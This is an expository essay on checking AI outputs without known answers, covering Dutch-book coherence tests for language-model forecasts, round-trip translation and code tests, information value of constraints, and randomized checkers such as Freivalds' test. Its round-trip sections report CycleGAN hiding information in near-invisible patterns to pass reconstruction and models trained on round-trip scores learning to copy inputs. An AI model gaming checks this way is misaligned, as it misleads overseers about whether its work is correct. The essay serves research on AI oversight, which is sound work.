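All ten rules follow from the axioms of probability, as do countless others. Bruno de Finetti found a single condition that covers them all. A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution agrees with every number in it. De Finetti treated the probabilities as prices for bets. If a forecaster gives an event 40%, anyone may buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. He proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it.

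*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) stresses that the theorem works in both directions. If no Dutch book can be made against a set of replies, no other test based on the rules of probability can find fault with them. A forecaster who passes Paleka and colleagues' ten checks might still break a rule that those checks don't cover.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a measure. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*. List the possible outcomes in enough detail to settle every event, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The bettor stakes *b*ᵢ on event *i*, and a negative stake is a bet against it. The *arbitrage profit* is

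max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is what the bettor makes in outcome *j*, the minimum is what they make in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the most they can guarantee by choosing the best set of bets. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could make any incoherence look as large as they liked by betting more. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers can solve quickly.

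Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about a stock's next-day return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. In one case the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, so the first two probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. At these prices, a bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two small ranges for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the large one for 0.2722. If the return lands in either small range, the bettor collects a third and pays out a third, and if it lands outside both, nobody pays anything. The bettor therefore keeps about 0.011 per unit staked in every case.

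The arbitrage profit is also a lower bound on the largest error among the stated probabilities. It equals the smallest change that makes them coherent, measured by the probability that moves most. Here that change raises the probabilities of the two small ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowers that of the large one to 0.8056, moving each by 0.011. The correct probabilities are themselves coherent, so at least one of the model's three replies is wrong by 1.1 percentage points or more. In the example of the colds, replies of 20% and 70% allow a profit of 0.05, which matches the minimum error of five points.

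One direction of this result has a short proof. Suppose some coherent set of probabilities matches every stated probability to within ε. If the coherent probabilities were the true ones, a bettor would earn at most ε on average per unit staked. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit, so it is also at most ε per unit staked.

Paleka and colleagues also measure inconsistency by a guaranteed profit, but they imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. The two measures can differ on which violation is worse. For example, replies of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation miss a sum of 100% by ten points, as do replies of 89% and 1%. Andrews and Sarkar's formula gives 0.05 for each pair, while Paleka and colleagues' formula gives 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second. In the first pair, the 60% reply implies 40% for the question, which is fairly close to 50%.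 In the second, the 89% reply implies 11% for the negation, which is a very different chance from 1% for an unlikely event.

Every version of the check depends on which events the overseer asks about. The replies of 0.4000 and 0.3833 look coherent unless the overseer also asks about the combined range. Adding events can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. The overseer also has to ask about the events one at a time. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 of their events about a stock into a single query, the arbitrage profit of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, fell nearly to zero.

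Coherence is still only weak evidence that a forecast is right. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and so gives probability 1 to every event that includes that outcome and 0 to every event that excludes it. If every stock did rise by 150%, every bet at those probabilities would break even, so no combination of bets can guarantee a profit, no matter which events the overseer asks about.

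The 14 events about a stock come from four ranges of return and their combinations. Suppose a forecaster is certain of one range and the return lands in another. Eight of the 14 events contain exactly one of those two ranges, so the forecaster is completely wrong about eight. Its *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes coded 0 or 1, is 8/14, or 0.57, where lower is better. Answering 50% to all 14 events scores 0.25, but those answers are badly incoherent. The four ranges can't each have a 50% chance, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.25 per unit staked by betting against all four. The more coherent forecaster is much less accurate here, but among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

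Coherence requires the 14 replies to follow from the probabilities of the four ranges, which must sum to one. Three of those probabilities remain free, and they determine the whole forecast, so many wrong forecasts are still coherent.

Andrews applies the same reasoning to choices. Suppose a system buys basket X when it could have afforded basket Y. Later, at different prices, it buys Y although X would have cost less. Assuming the system always prefers having more, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases. Sydney Afriat's theorem shows that purchases fit some fixed preferences exactly when they contain no contradiction of this kind, either directly or through a chain of purchases. An overseer can use this to test an AI shopping or investment agent, but Andrews warns that a system with consistent beliefs and preferences may still have terrible ones.

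### Round trips with a trusted inverse

A *round trip* means carrying out a task and then its inverse, and comparing the result with the starting point. If *f* is the task and *g* the inverse, the constraint is *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x*. How informative a pass is depends mostly on what performs the inverse.

Suppose a system claims that 8051 = 83 × 97. Finding those factors takes some searching, but checking them takes one multiplication, which the system cannot influence. Any two whole numbers whose product is 8051 are a valid factorization, so the overseer only has to exclude 1 × 8051. The same check works for numbers with hundreds of digits.

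Reversing a task to check an answer can fail to reveal errors if the reverse step discards information, even when that step is trusted. Squaring turns both 3 and −3 into 9, so an overseer who checks a square root by squaring it will accept the wrong sign. Similarly, if a standard program recovers the original exactly from a compressed file, nothing was lost, but the file may still be far larger than necessary.

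*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) has language models carry out both directions themselves, without the trusted program. The models lost information or invented details, so they did not recover the original input. Since the comparison is exact, each failure means that the model made a mistake in at least one direction. A success would be weaker evidence than the multiplication, because the model could make two mistakes that cancel out.

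### Round trips through another guess

Many tasks have no simple inverse, so the overseer relies on a model's prediction for the return step. A person who can't read Japanese can have a system translate a Japanese text back into English. A programmer can have a model describe some code and then write new code from the description. Protein designers have one model propose a chain of amino acids that should fold into a chosen shape, and another predict the shape that chain will take. Chemists have a model predict what the starting materials suggested for a synthesis would produce.

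These round trips have wide coverage. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) sends English passages through four other languages in turn before returning to English. The judge then only has to compare two English texts, so the test needs neither a human translation nor a stronger model that knows the other languages.

But when a round-trip translation fails, the fault may lie in the return step. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, took an English sentence inviting readers to look at a home page and translated it into Italian and back. The Italian was quite acceptable, but the English that came back was garbled. He also points out that even two human translators would not return a text word for word, so the overseer has to judge whether the meaning is preserved. The round trip is therefore a soft constraint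 for translation, though it is a hard one for factoring.

Passes can also mislead, for example when the system copies a word instead of translating it. Somers describes a web translator that turned "tit for tat" into *melharuco para o tat*, which is meaningless in Portuguese but came back as a perfect "tit for tat". The system had left "tat" in English, so that word came back unchanged. Somers explains that the systems of the time fell back on word-for-word translation when they couldn't analyse a sentence, and this tends to bring back the original words however bad the translation is.

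Systems trained on round trips can learn subtler ways to copy. CycleGAN, a program that converts images from one style to another, was trained to recover the original image from the converted one. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) showed that the program hid information about the original in a nearly invisible pattern in the converted image. The return step used that pattern to restore details that the visible image had lost.

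In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) ask a model to describe a piece of code in at most 128 characters, so that it summarizes the code instead of copying it. The description then replaces the code, the model writes new code to fit, and existing software tests check whether the new code works. In their experiment on open-source projects, the pieces of code ran from 32 to 384 characters, so a model could still copy a short one within the limit.

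They also measure how much the description helps, because the surrounding code sometimes makes the missing part so obvious that the model can restore it from a useless description. They repeat the return step with only a bare instruction to implement the missing code, then subtract that success rate. On a set of short programming problems, the model DeepSeekCoder succeeded in 40.2% of round trips, compared with about 10% with the bare instruction. An older Google model, PaLM 2-S, succeeded in 8.3%, slightly less often than with the bare instruction, so its descriptions did not help.

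The other way to pass wrongly is to make two errors that cancel. Suppose a translator swaps the French words for "left" and "right". It translates "turn left" as *tournez à droite*, which means "turn right", then makes the same mistake translating back and returns "turn left". More generally, let *h* be any invertible scrambling of the output. If the forward step computes *h*(*f*(*x*)) and the return step computes *g*(*h*⁻¹(*y*)), the scrambling cancels and the round trip still ends at *x*.

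Many wrong answers can pass a round-trip test. Ten English words can be matched with ten French words in 3,628,800 ways. Only one pairing is right, but a translator that used any one of them in both directions would pass every round trip. One known word, used as an anchor, reduces the number of possible pairings to 362,880. In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) proved that symmetries in images can likewise leave many solutions to an image conversion task with a perfect round-trip score, some of them useless.

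Real translators do not scramble words at random, and current models seem less prone to some classic failures. Skorobogat and colleagues found that frontier models told to translate faithfully tended to reproduce awkward phrasing when translating back instead of smoothing it over. Other errors disappear in the round trip because English cannot express them. If a French letter addresses a judge as *tu*, the form for friends and children, the English translation has an ordinary "you". *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, also acknowledges that its round trips can't rule out compensating errors.

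An overseer could make cancelling errors less likely by using an unrelated model for the return step. A translator with a correct French dictionary would turn *droite* into "right" and expose the mistake. Two models that learned from the same texts may still share a mistake, however. Allamanis and colleagues decided against mixing models because a good model might then fail only because its partner wrote confusing descriptions. They wanted to rank models fairly, but an overseer who wants to catch errors may prefer extra false alarms to missed errors.

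Back-translation can make people too confident in a translation. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), on translated manuals for farm machinery, cites a study of 52 users in which back-translation raised their confidence but did not improve their translations. It also cites a study with physicians in which back-translation revealed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic estimate of translation quality did. A reader who doesn't know the other language can notice a wrong dose in the back-translated text, unless the back-translation has corrected the error.

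Like other constraints, a round trip is weaker evidence once developers train on it. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a chemistry model by rewarding each output according to how likely the same model is to reconstruct the original input from it. A separate format check ensures that malformed outputs never earn more than well-formed ones. But the score still comes from the model being trained, and Allamanis and colleagues warn that training on a round-trip score can lead a model to repeat its input. In chemistry and protein design, at least, a laboratory can replace the model's reconstruction with a trusted inverse, by running the reaction or making the protein and measuring its shape.

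## Measuring how much a constraint says about correctness

An overseer with time for only one check needs to know which constraint is likely to catch the most errors. Abu-Mostafa defines a hint as a set of functions that includes the right one. Let *E* be a candidate's true error, and let *E*₁, *E*₂, … measure how badly it breaks each hint. He requires every *E*ₘ to be zero when *E* is zero, and he judges the quality of the hints by how reliably one can predict that *E* is near zero when every *E*ₘ is. An overseer has to make the same prediction, because they can measure the *E*ₘ but not *E*.

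Hints can also help a learner without narrowing the candidates. In *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Abu-Mostafa separates the question of whether examples contain enough information to determine a function from the question of whether there is a fast way to construct the function from them. His review *Hints* (1995) makes a similar distinction between a hint's information value and its complexity value. If someone factoring 8051 learns that one factor lies between 80 and 90, the hint adds no information, because 8051 already determines its factors, but it shortens the search to a handful of numbers. An overseer judging a finished answer mostly cares about information value.

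### Three voters and 256 functions

A constraint's information value is easiest to measure when one can list every possible function. Suppose a program turns three people's yes-or-no votes into a yes-or-no decision. There are eight possible patterns of votes, and the program can answer each one either way, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. In *Scientific American*, Abu-Mostafa (1995) compared hints to the game of twenty questions, where a few simple answers can narrow the search a lot. If each yes-or-no question halves the list, finding one function among 256 takes eight questions, or eight *bits* of information.

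Suppose the right function is majority rule, and the overseer knows only that it obeys three rules:

- **Voters alike:** if two people swap votes, the decision stays the same.
- **Flip:** if everyone changes their vote, the decision changes too.
- **Monotone:** if one person switches from no to yes, the decision can't switch from yes to no.

Under the voters-alike rule, the decision depends only on the number of yes votes, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so 2⁴ = 16 functions remain. The flip rule also leaves 16, because the eight patterns form four opposite pairs and the decision on one pattern determines the decision on its opposite. Listing the functions that satisfy the monotone rule gives 20. The last column of the table shows how often the remaining functions agree with majority rule, averaged over those functions and all eight patterns.

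| Rules the overseer applies | Functions left | Bits removed | Average share of patterns decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 0 | 50% |
| Voters alike | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| Flip | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| Monotone | 20 | 3.7 | 76% |
| Voters alike and flip | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Voters alike and monotone | 5 | 5.7 | 65% |
| Flip and monotone | 4 | 6 | 81% |
| All three | 1 | 8 | 100% |

The voters-alike and flip rules together remove six of the eight bits. The four functions left are majority rule, its opposite, "yes if the number of yes votes is odd" and "yes if it is even". They get eight, zero, two and six of the eight patterns right, an average of four, which is the same as guessing at random. This happens because whenever a function satisfies both rules, so does its opposite, and exactly one of the two is right on each pattern. Any constraint that a function and its opposite always satisfy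 together has this weakness. The backwards forecaster, which reported 1 − *p* whenever the right probability was *p*, passed the negation and paraphrase checks for the same reason.

The monotone rule removes slightly fewer bits than the others, but it raises the average to 76% because it excludes the opposite of majority rule. Adding the voters-alike rule then lowers the average to 65%. A true constraint never eliminates the right function, but it can eliminate functions that are nearly right. For example, the voters-alike rule excludes the functions that copy one person's vote, each of which is right on six of the eight patterns.

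Anchors can replace the monotone rule here. If the overseer knows that three yes votes should produce a yes, only majority rule and the odd-number rule remain of the four. If the overseer also knows that two yes votes should produce a yes, only majority rule remains.

With any odd number of voters, majority rule is still the only method that satisfies all three rules. The voters-alike rule makes the decision depend only on the number of yes votes, the monotone rule makes it yes from some threshold upwards, and the flip rule puts that threshold just above half. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved a more general theorem that allows abstentions and ties. It replaces the monotone rule with a stronger one, under which a single voter's change of mind is enough to break a tie. Simple majority is then the only method that satisfies all the conditions. Some relations in computing and physics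 also leave only one candidate.

With four voters, no abstentions and no tied decisions, no voting method satisfies all three rules. If everyone switches sides in a two-two split, the result is another two-two split. The voters-alike rule then requires the same decision, while the flip rule requires the opposite one. Abu-Mostafa points out that if no candidate can satisfy every hint, no candidate can match the true function exactly. An overseer who finds that no answer can meet every constraint should question the constraints before blaming the system.

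### Which errors get through

Counting treats all 255 wrong functions as equally likely, but programmers do not pick functions at random. One programmer might type "less than" instead of "greater than", which produces the opposite of majority rule. Another might require all three votes to be yes, and a third might read only the first ballot. Of these three mistakes, the monotone rule catches only the reversed comparison, the flip rule only the unanimity requirement, and the voters-alike rule only the single ballot.

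The flip rule lets through 15 of the 255 wrong functions, a miss rate of 6% if each function counts equally. But if nine in ten faulty programs contain a reversed comparison, which the rule lets through, its miss rate is at least 90%.

Bayes' theorem shows how much the miss rate matters. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right before the check, and let *m* be the miss rate. Right answers always pass a hard constraint, so

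P(right, given a pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

If 100 of 200 answers are right and the miss rate is 0.1, all 100 right answers pass along with 10 wrong ones, so a passing answer is right with probability 100/110, or 0.91. With a miss rate of 0.8, 80 wrong answers pass and the probability is only 0.56. For the flip rule, the miss rate of 0.06 from counting gives a probability of 0.94, while a miss rate of 0.9 gives 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 without checking.

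Real miss rates can be high. Zhang and colleagues found a miss rate of 60% on financial questions. At that rate, finding an answer consistent would raise its probability of being correct from 0.5 to about 0.63, even if right answers were always consistent.

The starting probability also matters, especially for hard questions. If only one answer in ten is right, then even with a miss rate of 0.1, ten right answers and nine wrong ones pass out of every hundred, so a passing answer has only a 0.53 probability of being right.

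A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Suppose half of 200 answers are right, right answers always pass, and each of two checks has a miss rate of 0.3, so 30 wrong answers pass the first check. If the checks are independent, 9 of those also pass the second, and an answer that passes both is right with probability 100/109, or 0.92. If the checks miss the same errors, all 30 pass the second, and the probability stays at 100/130, or 0.77. If the checks overlap partially, the probability depends on the second check's miss rate among the errors that the first one missed. If that rate is 0.6, 18 wrong answers remain and the probability is 0.85. Rewording a question and negating it probably overlap a good deal as checks, since a system with a firm false belief can pass both.

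The miss rate also depends on how many inputs the overseer tries. A program that requires unanimity breaks the flip rule on three of the four opposite pairs. One random pair therefore fails to expose it a quarter of the time, and two independent random pairs both fail one time in sixteen. Trying more pairs won't expose the reversed comparison, because it obeys the flip rule on all of them.

For soft constraints, the calculation also needs the share of right answers that fail. If the miss rate is 0.3 and a fifth of right answers fail, a pass raises the probability that an answer is right from 0.5 to 0.73, and a failure lowers it from 0.5 to 0.22. If no right answers failed, a pass would raise it to 0.77 and a failure would lower it to zero.

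If developers train a system until every answer passes, the miss rate becomes 1, and the formula returns the probability the overseer started with. The miss rate from before the training no longer applies.

Software testers estimate miss rates by planting errors in programs and counting how many go undetected. That is harder when nobody can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. An overseer may then have to use a miss rate measured on easier questions, but the system may make different mistakes on the hard ones.

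### How many correct examples a constraint saves

Learning theorists usually measure how many fewer correct examples a learner needs when it knows a constraint, rather than the probability that an answer satisfying the constraint is right. For an overseer, a correct example is an anchor, so these measures indicate how many anchors are still needed after applying the constraint.

The *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* measures the size of a set of yes-or-no functions as the largest number of inputs on which the set can produce every possible combination of answers. Ratsaby and Maiorov (1998), in *On the Value of Partial Information for Learning from Examples*, give the example of functions that return yes inside one interval of a line and no elsewhere. These functions can produce all four combinations on any two points, but they cannot return yes on the outer two of three points and no on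 the middle one, so the dimension is 2. The number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this dimension.

The 256 voting functions have a VC dimension of 8. The voters-alike rule and the flip rule each reduce it to 4, and the monotone rule reduces it to 3. Monotone functions can give any combination of answers on the three patterns with a single yes vote. They can't do this on any four patterns, because one of the four always contains all the yes votes of another, and a monotone function can't answer yes to the smaller pattern and no to the larger. The monotone rule is therefore the most useful of the three by VC dimension, although it leaves the most functions.

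Abu-Mostafa (1993), in *Hints and the VC Dimension*, showed how a hint changes the VC dimension. He also defined a VC dimension for the hint itself, which estimates how many examples of the hint a learner needs to "absorb" it. Such an example might be a pair of inputs that must produce the same output, and it can be made without knowing any correct answers.

The guarantees assume that the correct examples are a random sample from the same source as the later questions. This is hard for an overseer to satisfy, because their correct examples usually come from the easy questions. The guarantees also cover the worst case, so a learner may need far fewer examples in practice.

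Ratsaby and Maiorov asked how knowledge about a function trades off against examples of it. They bound the learner's error by a sum of two terms:

error ≤ ε(*m*, *d*, δ) + *I*(*n*, *d*).

The first term shrinks as the number of examples *m* grows. The second depends on *n*, the number of facts the learner has about the function, such as its average over some region. Each term is unaffected by the other quantity, so extra examples cannot make up for missing facts, or the reverse. Here *d* measures the richness of the set of functions the learner chooses from, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. In their model, the learner uses the facts to find a good set of functions, then uses the examples to pick one from it. They also assume a teacher who chooses the most useful facts possible. Few overseers can choose which constraints they know, so the result is closer to an upper limit on how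 much *n* facts can help.

The number of examples that a symmetry saves can be calculated exactly in some cases. A *group* is a collection of changes that one can combine and undo, such as all the ways to reorder a list. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, prove that if a function's output stays the same under every change in a finite group, each example is worth as many examples as the group has members. A list of ten numbers has 3,628,800 orderings, so if the order makes no difference to the output, one example can count as about 3.6 million.

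Their formula shows where this comes from. With *n* examples, the error is proportional to

(σ²*V*/*n*)^(*s*/(*s* + *d*/2)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the examples, *s* measures how smooth the function is, and *d* is the number of dimensions. *V* is the volume of the space of inputs after merging all inputs that the symmetry treats as the same. A finite group divides *V* by the group's size, which has the same effect as multiplying *n* by it.

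A continuous symmetry can also reduce *d*. On a globe, a quantity that does not change under rotation about the axis depends only on latitude, so *d* falls from 2 to 1. If *s* = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, and a thousand times as many examples would cut the error by a factor of about 250 instead of 100.

The theorem concerns kernel ridge regression, a standard way of fitting smooth functions to noisy data. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that in the worst case no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They assume independent random examples and an exact symmetry, so the result does not cover approximate symmetries, such as small rotations of handwritten digits.

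The full gain may appear only with many examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that, for functions on a sphere, the gain approaches the size of the group only as the number of examples grows. The voting functions gain less than the size of the group for a simpler reason, which is that swapping two identical votes changes nothing. Three voters have six orderings, but the voters-alike rule merges the eight vote patterns into four, a gain of two.

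Whatever its size, the gain multiplies the examples the learner already has, so it doesn't help an overseer who has no correct answers. The voting table shows the same limit, since the voters-alike rule left the average at 50%.

### Constraints that hold only partly

Many useful constraints are assumptions that may be only roughly true. In *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Balcan and Blum (2009) developed a theory for learners that have a few labelled examples, many unlabelled ones and an assumption about how the right rule relates to the data. They use a number χ(*h*, *x*) between 0 and 1 to score how well a rule *h* fits the assumption at an input *x*. The rule's *compatibility* is its average score over all inputs. They call one minus the compatibility the rule's "unlabeled error rate", and a learner can estimate it without knowing any correct answers.

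For example, researchers have classified web pages by *co-training*, in which a learner builds two classifiers that use different information about the same item. χ is 1 if the two classifiers agree on an item and 0 otherwise, so the unlabelled error rate is a consistency check that measures the share of items on which they disagree.

According to Balcan and Blum, the value of an assumption depends on how well the right rule satisfies it and how many other rules it can rule out given the data. In their example, a learner assumes that the boundary between two classes does not cut through a cluster of data points. If the points are spread evenly, there are no clusters, so every rule satisfies the assumption and the learner gains nothing.

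At the other extreme, they show that co-training can succeed with a single labelled example, at least when each classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary. They assume that the two sources of information are independent given the item's class, which resembles the condition that separated 0.92 from 0.77 for the pair of checks.

### Comparing constraints with other kinds of evidence

An overseer may have to choose between stating another constraint and paying for a few more correct answers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, devised a measure called PABI that puts constraints on the same scale as incomplete or unreliable labels. In its practical form,

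PABI = √(1 − *H*/ln |*C*|),

where |*C*| is the number of candidates at the start and *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, that remains after using the information. If a hard constraint leaves *k* equally likely candidates, *H* is ln *k*. PABI is then 0 for a constraint that excludes nothing and 1 for one that leaves a single candidate.

"Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision" applies PABI to tasks such as marking the names in a text. Each word gets the tag B if it begins a name, I if it continues one and O if it is outside any name. An I can only come after a B or another I. With one type of name, a two-word text has nine possible taggings, and this rule allows five of them: BB, BI, BO, OB and OO. PABI is therefore √(1 − ln 5/ln 9), or 0.52. When only some words are labeled, PABI is √(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of words without a label. By this measure, the rule is about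 as informative as correct labels for 27% of the words, and the overseer can state it without reading the text.

He and colleagues tested PABI on a name-tagging task with 18 types of names. Their learner had a small set of correct labels, covering about 31,000 words, and imperfect information about another 274,000. It scored 38% on a standard accuracy measure with only the small set and unlabelled text, and 61% with correct labels for everything. Across many kinds of imperfect information, PABI had a correlation of 0.92 with how much of the gap between those scores the learner closed. The test included constraints only in combination with incomplete labels, so it is weaker evidence about constraints alone.

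PABI assumes a finite list of candidates, all equally likely at the start, with exactly one of them right. In one case where PABI was 0.90, the learner achieved only 0.70 of the possible improvement. He et al. attribute this mainly to an imbalance in the labels, since 88% of the words were outside any name. Information that would help if all tags were equally likely helps less when a learner could usually be right by guessing O, the tag for words outside any name.

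The voting example has a similar problem. The voters-alike and flip rules together have a PABI of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for the monotone rule. Yet they leave the average at 50%, while the monotone rule raises it to 76%. PABI measures how much uncertainty a constraint removes, not how wrong the remaining candidates are. He and colleagues derived the measure from a theoretical bound on a learner's error, but left open whether one can write such a bound directly in terms of PABI when the information is a constraint.

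### When the constraint is false

A constraint can also help a learner for reasons unrelated to its content. Developers often restrict a model just to keep it simple, a practice called *regularization*, because a simpler model is less likely to memorize chance patterns in its examples. Abu-Mostafa (1994), in *How Hints Affect Learning*, points out that regularization can exclude the right function, because nobody has shown that the function satisfies the restriction. True hints never exclude it, so a learner can add any number without that risk.

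In *Financial Applications of Learning from Hints* (1994), Abu-Mostafa tested which of the two effects was at work. He trained neural networks to trade the US dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and the Swiss franc, using only the closing prices of the previous 21 days. The hint was that the two sides of an exchange rate are symmetric, so if a pattern in the dollar's price against the mark predicts that the dollar will rise, the same pattern in the mark's price against the dollar should predict that the mark will rise. Each network trained on 500 days of prices and traded over the next 253.

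The networks earned about 5% a year without the hint and about 10% with it. With a "noise" hint, which required random outputs on the same inputs, their returns were close to those without any hint. With a false hint, the reverse of the symmetry, they did worse than with no hint. The gain therefore came from the information about the market in the symmetry, and the effect of merely restricting the networks seems to have been negligible.

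Abu-Mostafa ultimately judged whether the symmetry was valid by whether it improved performance. He could do this because currency traders learn within days whether a trade made money. When outcomes stay unknown, an overseer cannot detect a false constraint this way and needs some other reason to believe a constraint, such as a proof or a law of physics.

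## Relations that settle an answer completely, or nearly so

In the voting example, a rule's miss rate depended on which mistakes programmers tend to make. For some problems, an overseer can limit the miss rate in advance, whatever the mistakes are. The checks that do this take far less work than producing the answer, and most of them use random numbers that the overseer picks.

### Checking a matrix product

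A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply matrix *A* by matrix *B*, one multiplies each row of *A* by each column of *B*, entry by entry, and adds up the results. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, this schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product *C* with about three million multiplications. The overseer flips a coin 1,000 times to make a list *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that with *C* times *r*. If *C* is correct, the two lists match for every *r*.

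Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but suppose a system returns *C* with rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). If the coin flips give *r* = (1, 1), then *Br* = (2, 4) and *A*(*Br*) = (10, 22), while *Cr* = (10, 23). The mismatch proves that *C* is wrong. The list *r* = (0, 1) also exposes the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't, so a single trial catches it half the time.

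Any wrong product fails the check for at least half of all possible lists. Suppose *C* has a wrong entry in column *j*, and pair up the lists that differ only in position *j*. Changing that position from 0 to 1 adds the correct entry to one side of the comparison and the wrong entry to the other, so the two sides can't match for both lists in a pair. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, and the trials together take 6% as much work as the schoolbook multiplication. Even if only one product in a hundred were right to begin with, one that passed all 20 trials would be right with probability above 99.99%.

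This probability comes from the overseer's coin flips, so the system's tendencies don't affect it. A system trained to pass the test gains nothing unless its products are correct. The system must commit to *C* before the overseer picks *r*, because anyone who knows *r* can easily construct a wrong *C* that passes the test. The arithmetic must also be exact, since rounding turns the hard constraint into a soft one.

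The same idea works for algebra. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree at no more than 100 points. If a system claims to have multiplied out 100 brackets such as (*x* + 3), the overseer can substitute a random whole number below a billion for *x* in both the original product and the expansion, then compare the results. A wrong expansion passes at most one time in ten million.

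### Testing a whole function

Freivalds' test judges one answer. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for a whole function, which needs none of its correct values. The inputs are strings of *n* zeros and ones, which one adds position by position with 1 + 1 = 0, and the output is a 0 or a 1. The function *f* is *linear* if

*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*)

for every *x* and *y*. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives an equivalent definition: there is a fixed set of positions, and *f* returns 1 exactly when an odd number of them contain a 1.

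Very few functions satisfy this relation. There are 1,024 ten-bit strings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions, but only 2¹⁰ of them are linear. By the measure used in the three-voter count, the relation removes 1,014 of the 1,024 bits.

There are more than 10³⁰ strings of length 100, so nobody could try every pair. The test instead picks *x* and *y* at random and checks the relation for that pair, which takes three questions to the system. If *f* passes on a share 1 − ε of all pairs, it agrees with some linear function on at least a share 1 − ε of all inputs. A function that passes on fewer than 99% of pairs has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 random trials. So 1,500 questions are enough to be fairly confident that *f* agrees with some linear function on at least 99% of inputs, however long the strings are.

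The test can't show which linear function *f* is close to, because every linear function passes every trial, including the one that always returns zero. But if the overseer knows that the correct function is linear, a few anchors can settle whether *f* is close to that one. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one matches a randomly chosen anchor half the time and matches 20 of them about one time in a million. Without the linearity test, 20 matches would be much weaker evidence, since a system that is wrong on 14% of inputs matches all 20 about one time in twenty.

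The anchors need to be random. If the overseer only knows correct values for strings whose last 50 positions are all zero, even knowing all of those values will not reveal a mistake about those positions. If the overseer has no system to test and wants to work out the function alone, it needs more anchors, one for each position, such as the values on the strings that contain a single 1. For strings of length 100, those 100 values determine all the others.

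### Repairing answers and checking programs

A function that is right on 99% of inputs may still be wrong on the one the overseer cares about. If the function is linear, the overseer can reduce this risk through *self-correction*. The overseer picks a random string *r*, asks for *f*(*x* + *r*) and *f*(*r*), and adds the two replies. If both are right, the sum is the correct value at *x*, because the contributions from *r* cancel. Each string is completely random on its own, so each reply is wrong with probability at most 1% and the sum with probability at most 2%. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) formally proves a bound of this type. Repeating the procedure 11 times and taking the majority reduces the chance of error to below one in 30 million, even if the system always fails when asked about *x* directly.

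Other problems allow the same trick. To multiply *x* by *y* (keeping only the remainder after division by some fixed number, so that random shifts hide the originals), the overseer can pick random numbers *r* and *s* and use

*xy* = (*x* + *r*)(*y* + *s*) − (*x* + *r*)*s* − *r*(*y* + *s*) + *rs*.

The system does the four multiplications, each on a random pair of numbers, and the overseer only adds and subtracts.

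*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) gives a general framework for such methods. A *program checker* receives a program and one input, and it may run the program on other inputs of its choice. It must almost certainly accept if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly reject if the program is wrong on the given input, no matter how the program behaves on other inputs. The checker must also do less work of its own than the program does, so it can't just solve the problem again.

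One of their examples checks a program that decides whether two networks *match*, meaning that renaming the points of one turns it into the other. If the program says that networks *G* and *H* match, the checker uses further replies to build the renaming point by point, then verifies it link by link. If the program says that they don't match, the checker has no renaming to inspect. Instead, it flips a coin to choose *G* or *H*, scrambles the names in a copy of that network and asks the program whether the copy matches *G*. A correct program says yes to copies of *G* and no to copies of *H*. But if the two networks do match, the program can't tell which one was copied and can only guess. If the checker repeats the test 20 times, the chance that every guess is right is about one in a million.

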